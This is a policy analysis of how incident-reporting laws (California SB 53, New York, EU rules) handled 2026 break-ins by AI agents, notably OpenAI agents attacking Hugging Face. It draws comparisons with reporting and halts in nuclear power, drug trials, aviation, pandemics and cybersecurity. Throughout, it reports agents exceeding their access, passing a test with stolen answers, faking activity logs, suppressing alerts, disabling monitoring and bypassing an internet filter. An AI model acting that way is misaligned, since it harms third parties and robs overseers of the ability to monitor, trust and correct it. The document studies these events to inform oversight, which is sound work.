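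That official would have had incomplete and partly misleading information. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) described one of the attackers as a "pre-release model" more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could reasonably have concluded that a dangerous product was about to go on sale, and might have tried to block the wrong launch. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that none of its upcoming models had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The same update disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. The message board became public on August 5, and OpenAI published its full technical account on August 26, 37 days after making the connection.

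### Did California's law require a report?

On August 10, two California State Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. The Assembly's agenda, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists Anthropic and OpenAI as the first speakers, followed by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The hearing followed reports of unauthorized operations by both developers' models, according to Daily Journal's *California lawmakers press OpenAI, Anthropic on AI cybersecurity risks* (2026).

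Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the OES homeland security division, told lawmakers that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. An OES spokesperson later said the law isn't meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can hardly check, since the reports are confidential and the state's first annual summary isn't due until January 2027.

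Snow's statement isn't a binding interpretation, since a court would decide whether an incident qualified. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the attack before he sued OpenAI in November. Still, a developer that finds its agents inside another company's network can now cite the OES statement as a reason not to report.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) are more cautious than Snow. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law and AI, they go through the four kinds of critical safety incident and conclude that the law arguably didn't require a report. "Loss of control" fairly describes what happened, but that kind of incident, like weight theft and catastrophic harm, requires actual harm. The attack caused no reported injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The remaining kind is deception of the developer,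 and Arnold and Llerena consider its conditions one at a time.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Arnold and Llerena think this might count as deception, but that the agents could also have simply been using every available means to solve the task. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. According to Mission Local, the METR and Redwood report of August 26 found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs that a developer uses to monitor its models is close to the behavior the law describes.

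SB 53 has an exception for tests designed to elicit deception, and accounts differ on whether it covers OpenAI's evaluation, ExploitGym. KQED states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill on assigned tasks, and nothing suggests that OpenAI designed it to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since the exception covers only such tests.

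Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest condition to meet. The attack did limited financial damage and fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of its actions, so greater hacking ability alone can't meet the condition.

OpenAI's later statements weaken the objection that the attack demonstrated no material increase in risk. On August 26 the company called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. But the company could reply that it was warning about the whole industry, not assessing what one model was about to do.

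OpenAI had a reasonable case for not reporting based on the facts public in July, but facts that became public in late August weakened it. Snow spoke 16 days before the METR and Redwood report came out, and OES doesn't appear to have revisited the question. The spokesperson's remark about the law's purpose, published on September 9, sounds like a defense of its original position.

Deadlines are also hard to apply because a company may need weeks of investigation to establish the fact that makes an incident reportable, such as a faked log. If discovery means learning that fact, the 15 days might have started in August, long after OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into another company. Arnold and Llerena argue that the purpose of a report is to produce the information needed to judge an incident, so the law shouldn't require a company to have that information before it reports.

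The other break-ins have received less legal analysis. Mission Local states that SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta and German cases either. That is probably right if nobody was hurt and the models didn't deceive their own developers. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models for such conduct during training and testing.

### Would New York, Illinois or the EU have required one?

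The New York and Illinois laws weren't yet in force, and would probably have made little difference if they had been, because their definitions match California's. A New York official might still read the deception item more broadly than OES did. The 24-hour deadline would not have applied under any state law, because the attack put nobody in imminent physical danger.

The EU rules come closest to covering the case, because OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI could still object that the Act's own definition excludes break-ins, or that the Act doesn't apply to internal tests.

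The objection about internal testing is weaker here because GPT-5.6 Sol, unlike the research model, was on the market. Its agents also broke into Hugging Face and copied some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI could argue that it was testing a version without the usual safeguards, which no customer could buy, but a regulator could answer that this was still the same model.

Hennis's article suggests that OpenAI has filed at least one serious incident report under the Act, but it isn't clear when, or whether the report concerned this attack. If it did, European officials may have received a report that California's emergency office did not require, even though the incident happened in California.

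The AI Office couldn't have enforced a July deadline at the time, because its enforcement powers began only in August. The Commission's first information requests came 40 days after OpenAI connected the attack to its agents. The Commission hasn't said the attack prompted them, and they could equally be the routine start of enforcement.

Anthropic has also signed the Code. If it became aware of its models' involvement by July 23, when it began halting tests, a five-day deadline would have fallen on July 28, two days before it told the public. It may have privately told the AI Office earlier.

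### The halts that followed

Several halts followed the break-ins. The developers made all of them, and none appears to have resulted from a mandatory incident report.

| Halt | Start | Information that prompted it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI suspends hacking tests while rebuilding a shared service | July 5 | Outage and alert | 9 days after agents gained administrator control |
| OpenAI stops ExploitGym | July 19 | Automated security alert | 8.5 days after the attack on Hugging Face began |
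| OpenAI shuts down the research model and its derivatives | By July 23, completed later | Its own investigation | 12 days or more after the attack began |
| Anthropic stops external hacking tests | July 23 | Probably OpenAI's disclosure | At least 12 weeks after its first break-in |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Announced August 18 | The Hugging Face investigation | Announced 38 days after the attack began |
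| OpenAI pauses most work with its most capable models | By September 25 | Accounts differ | Within 5 days of a new incident, on one account |

Anthropic's halt comes closest to one triggered by a report. It began two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its incident, which suggests that the news led Anthropic to check its own tests, although the company may have had other reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes stopping external hacking evaluations and pausing riskier training environments for several weeks. If OpenAI's disclosure did prompt the halt, it did so within two days and without any official's involvement. A confidential report to a state office could not have had that effect unless the office passed the warning on.

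*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's August pause covered only some aspects of training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Research and customer products continued. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It used the time to strengthen security and move staff to safety work, and described the cost and delay as significant.

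In August, OpenAI separately paused some internal work on Astra, its next major model, because the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. This pause depended on a finding about the model's abilities, not on an incident. Such a finding can justify a halt before a model has done anything wrong, but the duty to report critical safety incidents would not produce one, since it begins only after an event.

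OpenAI's September halt was broader. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to September 20, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and by September 25 had announced that it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. If the first account is right, OpenAI went from a fairly minor breach to a broad pause within five days, whereas in June it had let a hacking test continue despite a genuine alert.

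OpenAI now also expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The June 27 alert was real, so if it had been in that category, this rule would have required a stop two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was still working out its severity levels in August, so it is unclear whether the alert would have qualified.

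OpenAI also tested software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company concluded that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. But even a warning one day before the breach would have come more than nine days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test.

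## How quickly have reports led to halts in other fields?

Nuclear plants, drug companies, airlines, governments and banks have to report certain emergencies to an authority. The cases below resemble the AI break-ins of 2026. Operators who stopped usually did so before reporting. When an authority ordered a halt, the deciding evidence usually came from a source other than the compulsory report.

### Nuclear power

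Owners of US nuclear power plants must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, when certain things go wrong. The rule, 10 CFR 50.72, has three main limits, according to the text in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*:

- **one hour** after the plant declares an emergency, or departs from its license conditions to deal with one
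- **four hours** after staff begin a shutdown that the license requires, or after the protection system shuts down a running reactor
- **eight hours** after an event that seriously degrades the plant's safety, or that could have prevented a safe shutdown

Except for emergency declarations, these limits start when the event happens, not when someone notices it. A plant that took five hours to notice an automatic shutdown would already have missed its deadline. The NRC can demand this because operators watch the reactor's instruments around the clock. AI developers have no comparable monitoring. The alert that led OpenAI to stop its hacking test came about 199 hours after the attack on Hugging Face began.

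Operators make the four-hour calls after the halt has begun. In an automatic shutdown, the protection system stops the chain reaction without a human decision when instruments detect a reading outside a preset limit. In a manual shutdown, operators must stop the reactor for faults specified in the license, and they phone the NRC once they have begun.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why the call still matters. At about 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds of a fault in its cooling system. But a reactor core stays hot after the chain reaction stops, and coolant was escaping through a valve that the operators didn't know was stuck open. Serious damage to the core began roughly two hours later. The company first called the NRC's regional office at about 7:00 and reached an answering service. Officials got the message when the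 office opened at about 7:45. A call within the first hour would have given outside experts a chance to spot the leak before the serious damage began.

Eleven months later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1980) introduced the first version of the rule, which required a phone call within one hour of any significant event. The NRC now staffs its response center at all hours to take these calls and start a federal response (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2*). Within an hour of declaring any emergency above the lowest class, a plant must switch on a data link to the NRC. Its staff must report immediately if conditions worsen or the plant behaves in a way they don't understand, and they must keep a phone line open if the NRC asks. An official in California or New York who receives a report about an AI model gets a short written statement, with no right to a data link,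 immediate updates or an open phone line.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives two reasons for requiring immediate reports: it may have to act at once to protect the public, and it needs accurate information when the public is worried. It can order a plant to shut down immediately, as it did with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania on March 31, 1987, days after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. That information came from a tip. The owner's mandatory phone reports were unlikely to reveal it, because the operators who had been sleeping were also responsible for making them.

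The rules for nuclear plants also cover near misses, which the AI laws leave out. Under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces, a plant has one hour after discovering a cyberattack to report it if the attack harmed its safety functions, and four hours if it could have harmed them. Such broad duties produce many calls about minor events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) announced that the agency would consider a petition to abolish immediate calls for anything short of an emergency. The rule still required these calls in July 2026.

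When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1994) wrote rules for storing spent fuel, commenters asked for emergency reports within minutes because local authorities might have to protect people nearby. The commission agreed that emergencies were urgent but set the limit at one hour from the declaration, with state and local authorities to be notified first.

### Clinical trials

Companies that test drugs on people have much longer to report. In the EU and the United States, the sponsor of a trial has at most seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and 15 days for other serious unexpected reactions. The US Food and Drug Administration can stop a trial with a *clinical hold*, which it can impose by phone and explain in writing later. France's medicines regulator, ANSM, can also suspend a trial.

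In January 2016, a drug trial in the French city of Rennes went badly wrong. Biotrial, a research company, was testing an experimental drug in people for the first time on behalf of Bial, a Portuguese drug maker. French government inspectors d'Autume and Duhamel (2016) reconstructed the events almost hour by hour in *Enquete sur des incidents graves*. ANSM's *Chronologie de l'évaluation et du déroulement de l'essai clinique* (2016) records when dosing began.

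| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, January 6 | Eight volunteers begin taking a daily dose, six of them the drug and two a placebo |
| Sunday, January 10, 20:23 | A Biotrial doctor asks for one volunteer's transfer to hospital |
| Monday, January 11, 5:12 | The volunteer scores 14 out of 15 on a scale of consciousness |
| Monday, from 8:00 | Biotrial gives the other seven their sixth dose |
| Monday, about 9:00 | A Biotrial doctor phones the hospital for news |
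| Monday, 9:56 | The volunteer's score has fallen to 8 |
| Monday, late afternoon | Biotrial and Bial suspend dosing |
| Wednesday, January 13 | Biotrial emails ANSM that it is stopping the study |
| Thursday, January 14, 16:49 | Biotrial sends ANSM an urgent email describing the injuries and its response |

The five other volunteers on the drug entered hospital between January 13 and 15. The first volunteer died. The effect of the extra dose is uncertain because nobody had established how the drug caused the injuries.

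Less than 12 hours passed between the transfer request on Sunday night and the next round of doses. Even an immediate report would have given ANSM very little time to stop the Monday dose, and a report on the seventh day would have come six days after that dose. A phone call from Biotrial to the hospital before 8:00 would have worked better than either. Doctors there already knew the patient had got worse and had called the neurologist back at 7:30.

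Biotrial's staff told the inspectors that they had expected the volunteer to return, that the hospital hadn't called them and that nobody had asked whether to continue. The transfer letter had mentioned a possible link to the drug. Biotrial had many written procedures, but the inspectors found none for this situation. The trial protocol set a threshold for suspending dose increases but no conditions for stopping a group partway through. OpenAI's responders were in a similar position on June 27, 2026, when they traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue.

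Biotrial defended its timing by pointing to the seven-day limit. The inspectors replied that French law separately requires new safety facts to be reported without delay, and that suspending a trial after a serious injury counts as one. Biotrial answered that the suspension was only a precaution, since nobody had yet shown that the drug was responsible. The inspectors rejected this but conceded that the rules were vague and that the division of reporting duties between Biotrial and Bial was unclear. They also doubted that limits of seven and 15 days could let a regulator intervene in an emergency.

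By the time ANSM heard about the accident, the companies had already taken the most important step. The inspectors still counted the delay as a major failing, because other companies might have been testing similar drugs and ANSM could have suspended those trials too. Johnson & Johnson's drug arm, Janssen, suspended its own trials of a similar drug that month after the accident became public. Anthropic's halt two days after OpenAI's disclosure may have happened the same way.

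### Aviation

A plane crash becomes public within hours, so slow reporting is seldom the problem. US airlines must notify accident investigators immediately, and manufacturers must report certain failures to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of determining that one occurred. If the FAA finds an emergency, it can ground planes with an order that takes effect immediately. A company can challenge the order in court, but the planes stay grounded in the meantime unless a judge intervenes.

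On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA didn't ground the model. On November 7 it ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots on how to respond if faulty sensor data made the plane push its own nose down, and Boeing worked on a software fix. An internal FAA analysis that December, which a congressional committee published a year later, estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Even with this estimate, the FAA judged that the warning to pilots would be enough until the fix was ready.

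On March 10, 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day. By March 13, more than 40 countries had banned it, including every EU member state, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. The FAA had maintained that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. Canada grounded the jets a few hours before the United States did, citing satellite tracking that suggested the two crashes were similar but did not prove it.

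The FAA changed its position on March 13 because investigators had recovered wreckage showing how the Ethiopian plane was configured just after takeoff, and analysts had refined the satellite data on its flight path. The grounding order, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), says the similarities between the two crashes "warrant further investigation of the possibility of a shared cause". The FAA didn't claim to know the cause, but it needed physical evidence that the crashes might be related, while many other regulators had considered two crashes of a new model within five months enough.

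The FAA grounded the 737 MAX about three and a half days after the second crash. Its stricter standard delayed the order by perhaps two days compared with the earliest regulators, and no other MAX crashed in that time. The harmful delay was the 132 days between the crashes, which a shorter reporting window would not have reduced.

The small size of the fleet made the grounding easier, because airlines could move many passengers to other aircraft. Louisville Public Media (2019) reported that there were 387 of these planes in the world, 74 of them registered in the United States. The order let planes already in the air finish their flights and allowed special permits to fly empty planes to a base for storage or repair. A halt to an AI service that hospitals or banks rely on would need similar arrangements for work in progress, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for any.

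### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that may become an international emergency. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO, so the two steps together should take three days at most. An event qualifies if it meets at least two of four conditions:

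- a serious impact on public health
- an unusual or unexpected character
- a significant risk of spreading internationally
- a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade

The WHO can't order a halt, because only governments can close a border or lock down a city. Its director-general can declare a *public health emergency of international concern* after consulting a committee of experts, and then issue recommendations. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), added a higher alert level called a pandemic emergency, but the WHO can still only recommend measures in response.

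On December 31, 2019, three sources alerted WHO to the outbreak that became COVID-19. Its China office saw a public bulletin from Wuhan's health authority, its monitoring software picked up a translated news article, and Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to ask about the reports. *COVID-19* (2023), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, records that all three relied on public information. WHO asked China for details on January 1 and received some on January 3.

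WHO declared an emergency 30 days after the first news, on January 30. WHO (2020) lists the main steps in its own chronology. On January 14 it tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of transmission between people, although it told reporters the same day that limited transmission was possible. Chinese experts confirmed transmission on January 20. The committee met on January 22 and 23 and split evenly. Several members wanted more information and disliked having to choose between a full emergency and none, since the rules had no intermediate warning. By January 30 there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, and the committee agreed that the outbreak was an emergency.

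The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by January 22, eight days before WHO declared an emergency. It concluded that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus and that WHO could have told governments to assume the virus was spreading between people until the evidence showed otherwise. WHO's defenders can reply that it had warned every government by January 5 and that the rules required it to weigh the available evidence.

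The strictest early halt was the lockdown of Wuhan on January 23, after 830 reported cases and 25 deaths. Outside China, some governments acted soon after the declaration. The United States announced a ban on most foreign travelers from mainland China on January 31, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020). Most countries did little until March, and the panel called February 2020 a "lost month". It blamed a failure to appreciate the threat and a belief that waiting would do less harm than acting, and a faster report would not have changed that belief.

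### Cybersecurity

Europe's cybersecurity laws have some of the shortest reporting windows outside the nuclear industry. Under the NIS2 directive, operators of essential services such as energy and health care, along with many other firms, must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The authority must reply with initial feedback, within 24 hours where possible, and give advice on request. None of the AI rules requires the recipient to answer a report.

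The Cyber Resilience Act sets the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for makers of software and connected devices, who have to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The duty was due to begin on September 11, 2026.

Banks and other financial firms are subject to DORA, the EU's law on their digital resilience. Its time limits are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), and Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* reproduces the relevant article. A firm must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If $t_a$ is the time of awareness and $t_c$ the time of classification, the deadline for an incident classified within those 24 hours is

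$$t_{\text{report}} = \min(t_c + 4,\; t_a + 24) \text{ hours}$$

Suppose a bank notices an intrusion at 9:00 on Monday. If it classifies the intrusion as major at 15:00, its DORA notice is due at 19:00 that day. If it classifies it as major at 8:00 on Tuesday, the notice is due at 9:00, 24 hours after the bank noticed the intrusion. If it classifies it as major after the first 24 hours, the notice is due within four hours of the classification. Slow deliberation can therefore postpone a DORA notice, as it may postpone a report in California, but a bank has at most four hours to file after the classification, compared with 15 days in California.

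DORA's deadline is workable partly because its test for a major incident uses measures such as the number of customers affected, the hours of downtime and the cost. The US state laws' test for deception by a model, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is much harder to apply in four hours.

There don't seem to be any published figures on how many first notices under these three laws arrive on time. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty is too new to have produced any, and DORA has applied to financial firms only since January 2025. So far, the deadlines show only how quickly lawmakers think companies can report.

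One of the fastest official halts in cybersecurity followed a voluntary disclosure. On December 13, 2020, the US security company FireEye, itself a victim, revealed that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, network management software made by SolarWinds. That night the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions and to confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. But customers had been installing the compromised updates since the spring, so the attackers had already had access to government networks for months.

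CISA could act so quickly because it already had the power to issue emergency orders to those agencies, and because FireEye had published technical details that others could check. The order named specific versions of one product, so every agency knew what to switch off. It didn't apply to private companies that used the same software.

### What made a quick halt possible

The table compares how long it took to stop in each case.

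| Case | What prompted the halt | Who halted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Instrument readings | Automatic system | Seconds |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | A tip about sleeping operators | NRC | Days after the tip |
| Rennes, 2016 | One volunteer's worsening condition | Biotrial and Bial | Under a day after the transfer request, but after one more dose |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Wreckage and satellite data | FAA | 3.5 days after the second crash, 135 after the first |
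| Wuhan, 2020 | Growing case numbers and proof of transmission | Chinese authorities | 23 days after WHO learned of the outbreak |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A security company's disclosure | CISA | Hours after the disclosure, months after the attack began |

Only the reactor, the drug trial and the SolarWinds software stopped within a day of the warning that prompted the halt. The reactor stopped that quickly because engineers had decided in advance which readings would shut it down. At Rennes, where no one had made such a decision, trained doctors continued by default. AI developers could write their own stopping rules, as OpenAI has done with its new instruction to pause after a severe alert unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But no AI law in the EU, California or New York makes particular faults a legal reason to stop, as a reactor's license does.

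Fast official halts also required an agency that already had the power to order them and staff available to do so. The NRC has both, and CISA had both when it acted on a Sunday night. For AI, the power and the staff are mostly in different places. California's emergency office has people on duty overnight but can't order a halt. The European Commission can press a developer to withdraw a model but hasn't disclosed a comparable duty desk. Licensed uses of AI are an exception. California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis in October 2023, about three weeks after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

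A quick halt is also easier when it does little harm and everyone knows what to stop. Suspending a drug trial harms almost nobody, and CISA could name the software versions involved. AI developers are in much the same position when the problem is an internal test or a training run, but a public model is harder to stop. Even inside OpenAI, finding the last running version of the model that had attacked Hugging Face took until July 29, 2026.

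Outside evidence is the condition that AI lacks most. Regulators could compare the two MAX crashes using satellite tracks and wreckage that didn't depend on Boeing's account, and WHO learned about Wuhan from the press. A victim of the SolarWinds attack found the flaw and published it. When an AI model breaks into another company, the victim may hold some evidence, as Hugging Face did. But when a model deceives its developer or misbehaves in an internal test, nearly all the evidence is in the developer's logs, and an official deciding on a halt can see only what the company chose to report.

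## How far can reports that companies file about themselves be trusted?

An official who gets a report about an AI model usually depends on the model's developer for the facts. The developer may file nothing, leave out the fact that matters most, or file so many reports that nobody notices the important one. Other industries have had all of these problems, and researchers have measured some of them.

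### Why a developer might file nothing

Sometimes the developer doesn't know that an incident has happened. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Even an honest developer would miss an incident if its model had switched off the only alert for it. Nuclear reactors and drugs can also fail unnoticed, but they don't tamper with the instruments used to monitor them.

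Staff may also see an incident without realizing they should report it. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health workers didn't know how to report a drug's side effects. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) set out to update an earlier review, which had found that health professionals' knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to under-reporting. An AI company can train its own staff more easily than a country can train all its doctors, so ignorance of the rules should matter less for AI.

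A developer that knows about an incident may correctly conclude that no law requires a report. California's SB 53 defines incidents so narrowly that the state's emergency office, OES, said the attack on Hugging Face didn't qualify. Pho reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers that gap a mistake. The gap could be large. According to the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in November, the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Most probably fell outside SB 53, since a developer generally doesn't have to report a loss of control that hurts nobody.

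The lawsuit may also give developers a reason to keep quiet about incidents. Bonta used OpenAI's own count when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". He is asking the court to order changes to the company's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would together owe only $400,000, so the threat to profits is far more serious. The claims rest on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A developer could therefore face a similar suit even if it had met every deadline in SB 53.

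The penalty for not reporting, at most $1 million per violation under SB 53, looks small next to that, and the law gives private parties no right to sue, as the National Law Review notes. A developer that considered only the money might therefore prefer not to report a doubtful case. But an employee, a victim or a journalist might reveal the incident later, which would make the silence look deliberate. OpenAI published a good deal about the Hugging Face attack before Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in October, so fear of liability doesn't stop companies from disclosing anything at all.

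### How many reports go missing in medicine

The best measurements of missing reports come from drug safety. Most countries ask doctors and other health workers to report suspected side effects to a national body, usually voluntarily. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, searched for all hospital and general practice studies, whatever their design, that estimated the share of side effects that went unreported. Each study compared the reports with a more intensive count of the reactions patients had.

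The search found 37 studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. At the median, about 16 drug reactions went unreported for every one reported. Studies that looked for one serious reaction to one drug found a lower median of 85%. Hospitals and general practices had similar rates overall.

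Figures for severe reactions vary widely, as the examples in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* show.

| Study | Cases found | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, toxic epidermal necrolysis (a life-threatening skin reaction), over six years | 674 | 4% |
| Australia, anaphylaxis caused by drugs other than antimicrobials | 80 | 47.5% |
| Australia, severe skin reactions at one hospital center | 81 | 71.6% |

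The Canadian result is the most worrying because toxic epidermal necrolysis is hard to miss and doctors know that drugs cause it. Even a reaction this severe can evidently go unreported.

The 94% figure has limits even for medicine. The studies are all at least 20 years old, and they used very different methods, so the median combines results that aren't strictly comparable. Some of the unreported reactions were probably mild and already well known, so the regulator would have learned little from reports of them.

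AI developers could be much better at reporting than doctors. Doctors are busy and gain nothing by filling in a form, while frontier developers have lawyers, detailed logs and a legal duty to report. Only a few companies have to comply, so an official could get to know each of them. But a doctor who reports a side effect is reporting on somebody else's product, while a developer is reporting on its own and may face a lawsuit or an emergency pause as a result.

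Nobody can currently measure what share of AI incidents go unreported. Hazell and Shakir could estimate how many reports of drug reactions were missing because researchers had counted the reactions separately, for example by checking patients closely. Outsiders can't make a similar check by searching a developer's logs, so an official who hears nothing from a developer for a year can't tell whether any incidents occurred.

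### The Cruise robotaxi crash

In October 2023 a California regulator stopped the driverless taxi service that Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran in San Francisco, after the company had given an incomplete account of an accident. In August the state's Public Utilities Commission had allowed Cruise to charge for rides around the clock, but weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked it to halve its fleet in the city after two incidents, including a collision with a fire truck, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*.

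On October 2, at about 9:30 p.m., a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping again. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes the rest of the sequence.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
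|---|---|
| October 2 | The crash |
| October 3 | Cruise meets the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. The video they see ends at the taxi's first stop, and Cruise doesn't mention the dragging. |
| Between October 3 and 13 | The DMV learns of the dragging from another government agency and asks Cruise for the rest of the video. |
| October 13 | The DMV receives the full video. |
| October 24 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits with immediate effect. |

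Cruise disputed this account. Its spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the DMV the complete video several times on October 3. The DMV stood by its order, and the Highway Patrol, whose officers had been at the meeting, backed the DMV. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the whole video but had internet problems. It also found that they hadn't told the regulators about the dragging because they expected the video to make it clear. Both sides could therefore have been honest about what they remembered, even if the regulators left the meeting without learning about the dragging, the most important fact.

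The written record is worse for Cruise. Under a federal order, companies had to file a first report on a serious crash involving a driverless car within one day. Cruise's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The AI laws set the same one-day deadline for reporting imminent danger, but the short deadline didn't help in this case because the report omitted the part of the accident that Cruise's own software had caused.

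The DMV gave two legal grounds for the suspension. One was that the vehicles were not safe for the public, since a taxi that pulls over with a person underneath may not be able to respond properly to such accidents. The other was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Both grounds depended on the dragging, which the DMV learned about only because another agency mentioned it. Cruise's video then confirmed it. Cruise's first account, in which the robotaxi stopped as it should after hitting a pedestrian whom another car had thrown in front of it, would hardly have justified a suspension.

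Because of the missing fact, the DMV did not get the full video until 11 days after the crash. It then took another 11 days to issue the order, so an honest account on October 3 would not necessarily have produced a halt that week. Once the DMV decided, the halt was quick. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the department can suspend permits immediately when it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety. A request for a hearing would not have delayed the order. Within days, Cruise also grounded its driverless fleet in every other city, according to Fortune (2023).

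The second ground gives companies with a DMV permit a strong reason to be candid, because they can lose the permit for misleading the regulator as well as for the accident. AI developers do not face this risk because they need no permit to run a model in California, New York or the EU. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty is only a fine.

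An AI incident inside a company would be easier to misdescribe than the Cruise accident, which happened on a busy street and involved police, firefighters and a surviving victim, so several organizations knew parts of the story. If a model deceives its developer during an internal test, the developer may be the only one that knows. Drug companies are in a similar position when patients' reports reach them first, and *Why are there deadly drugs?* mentions documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators.

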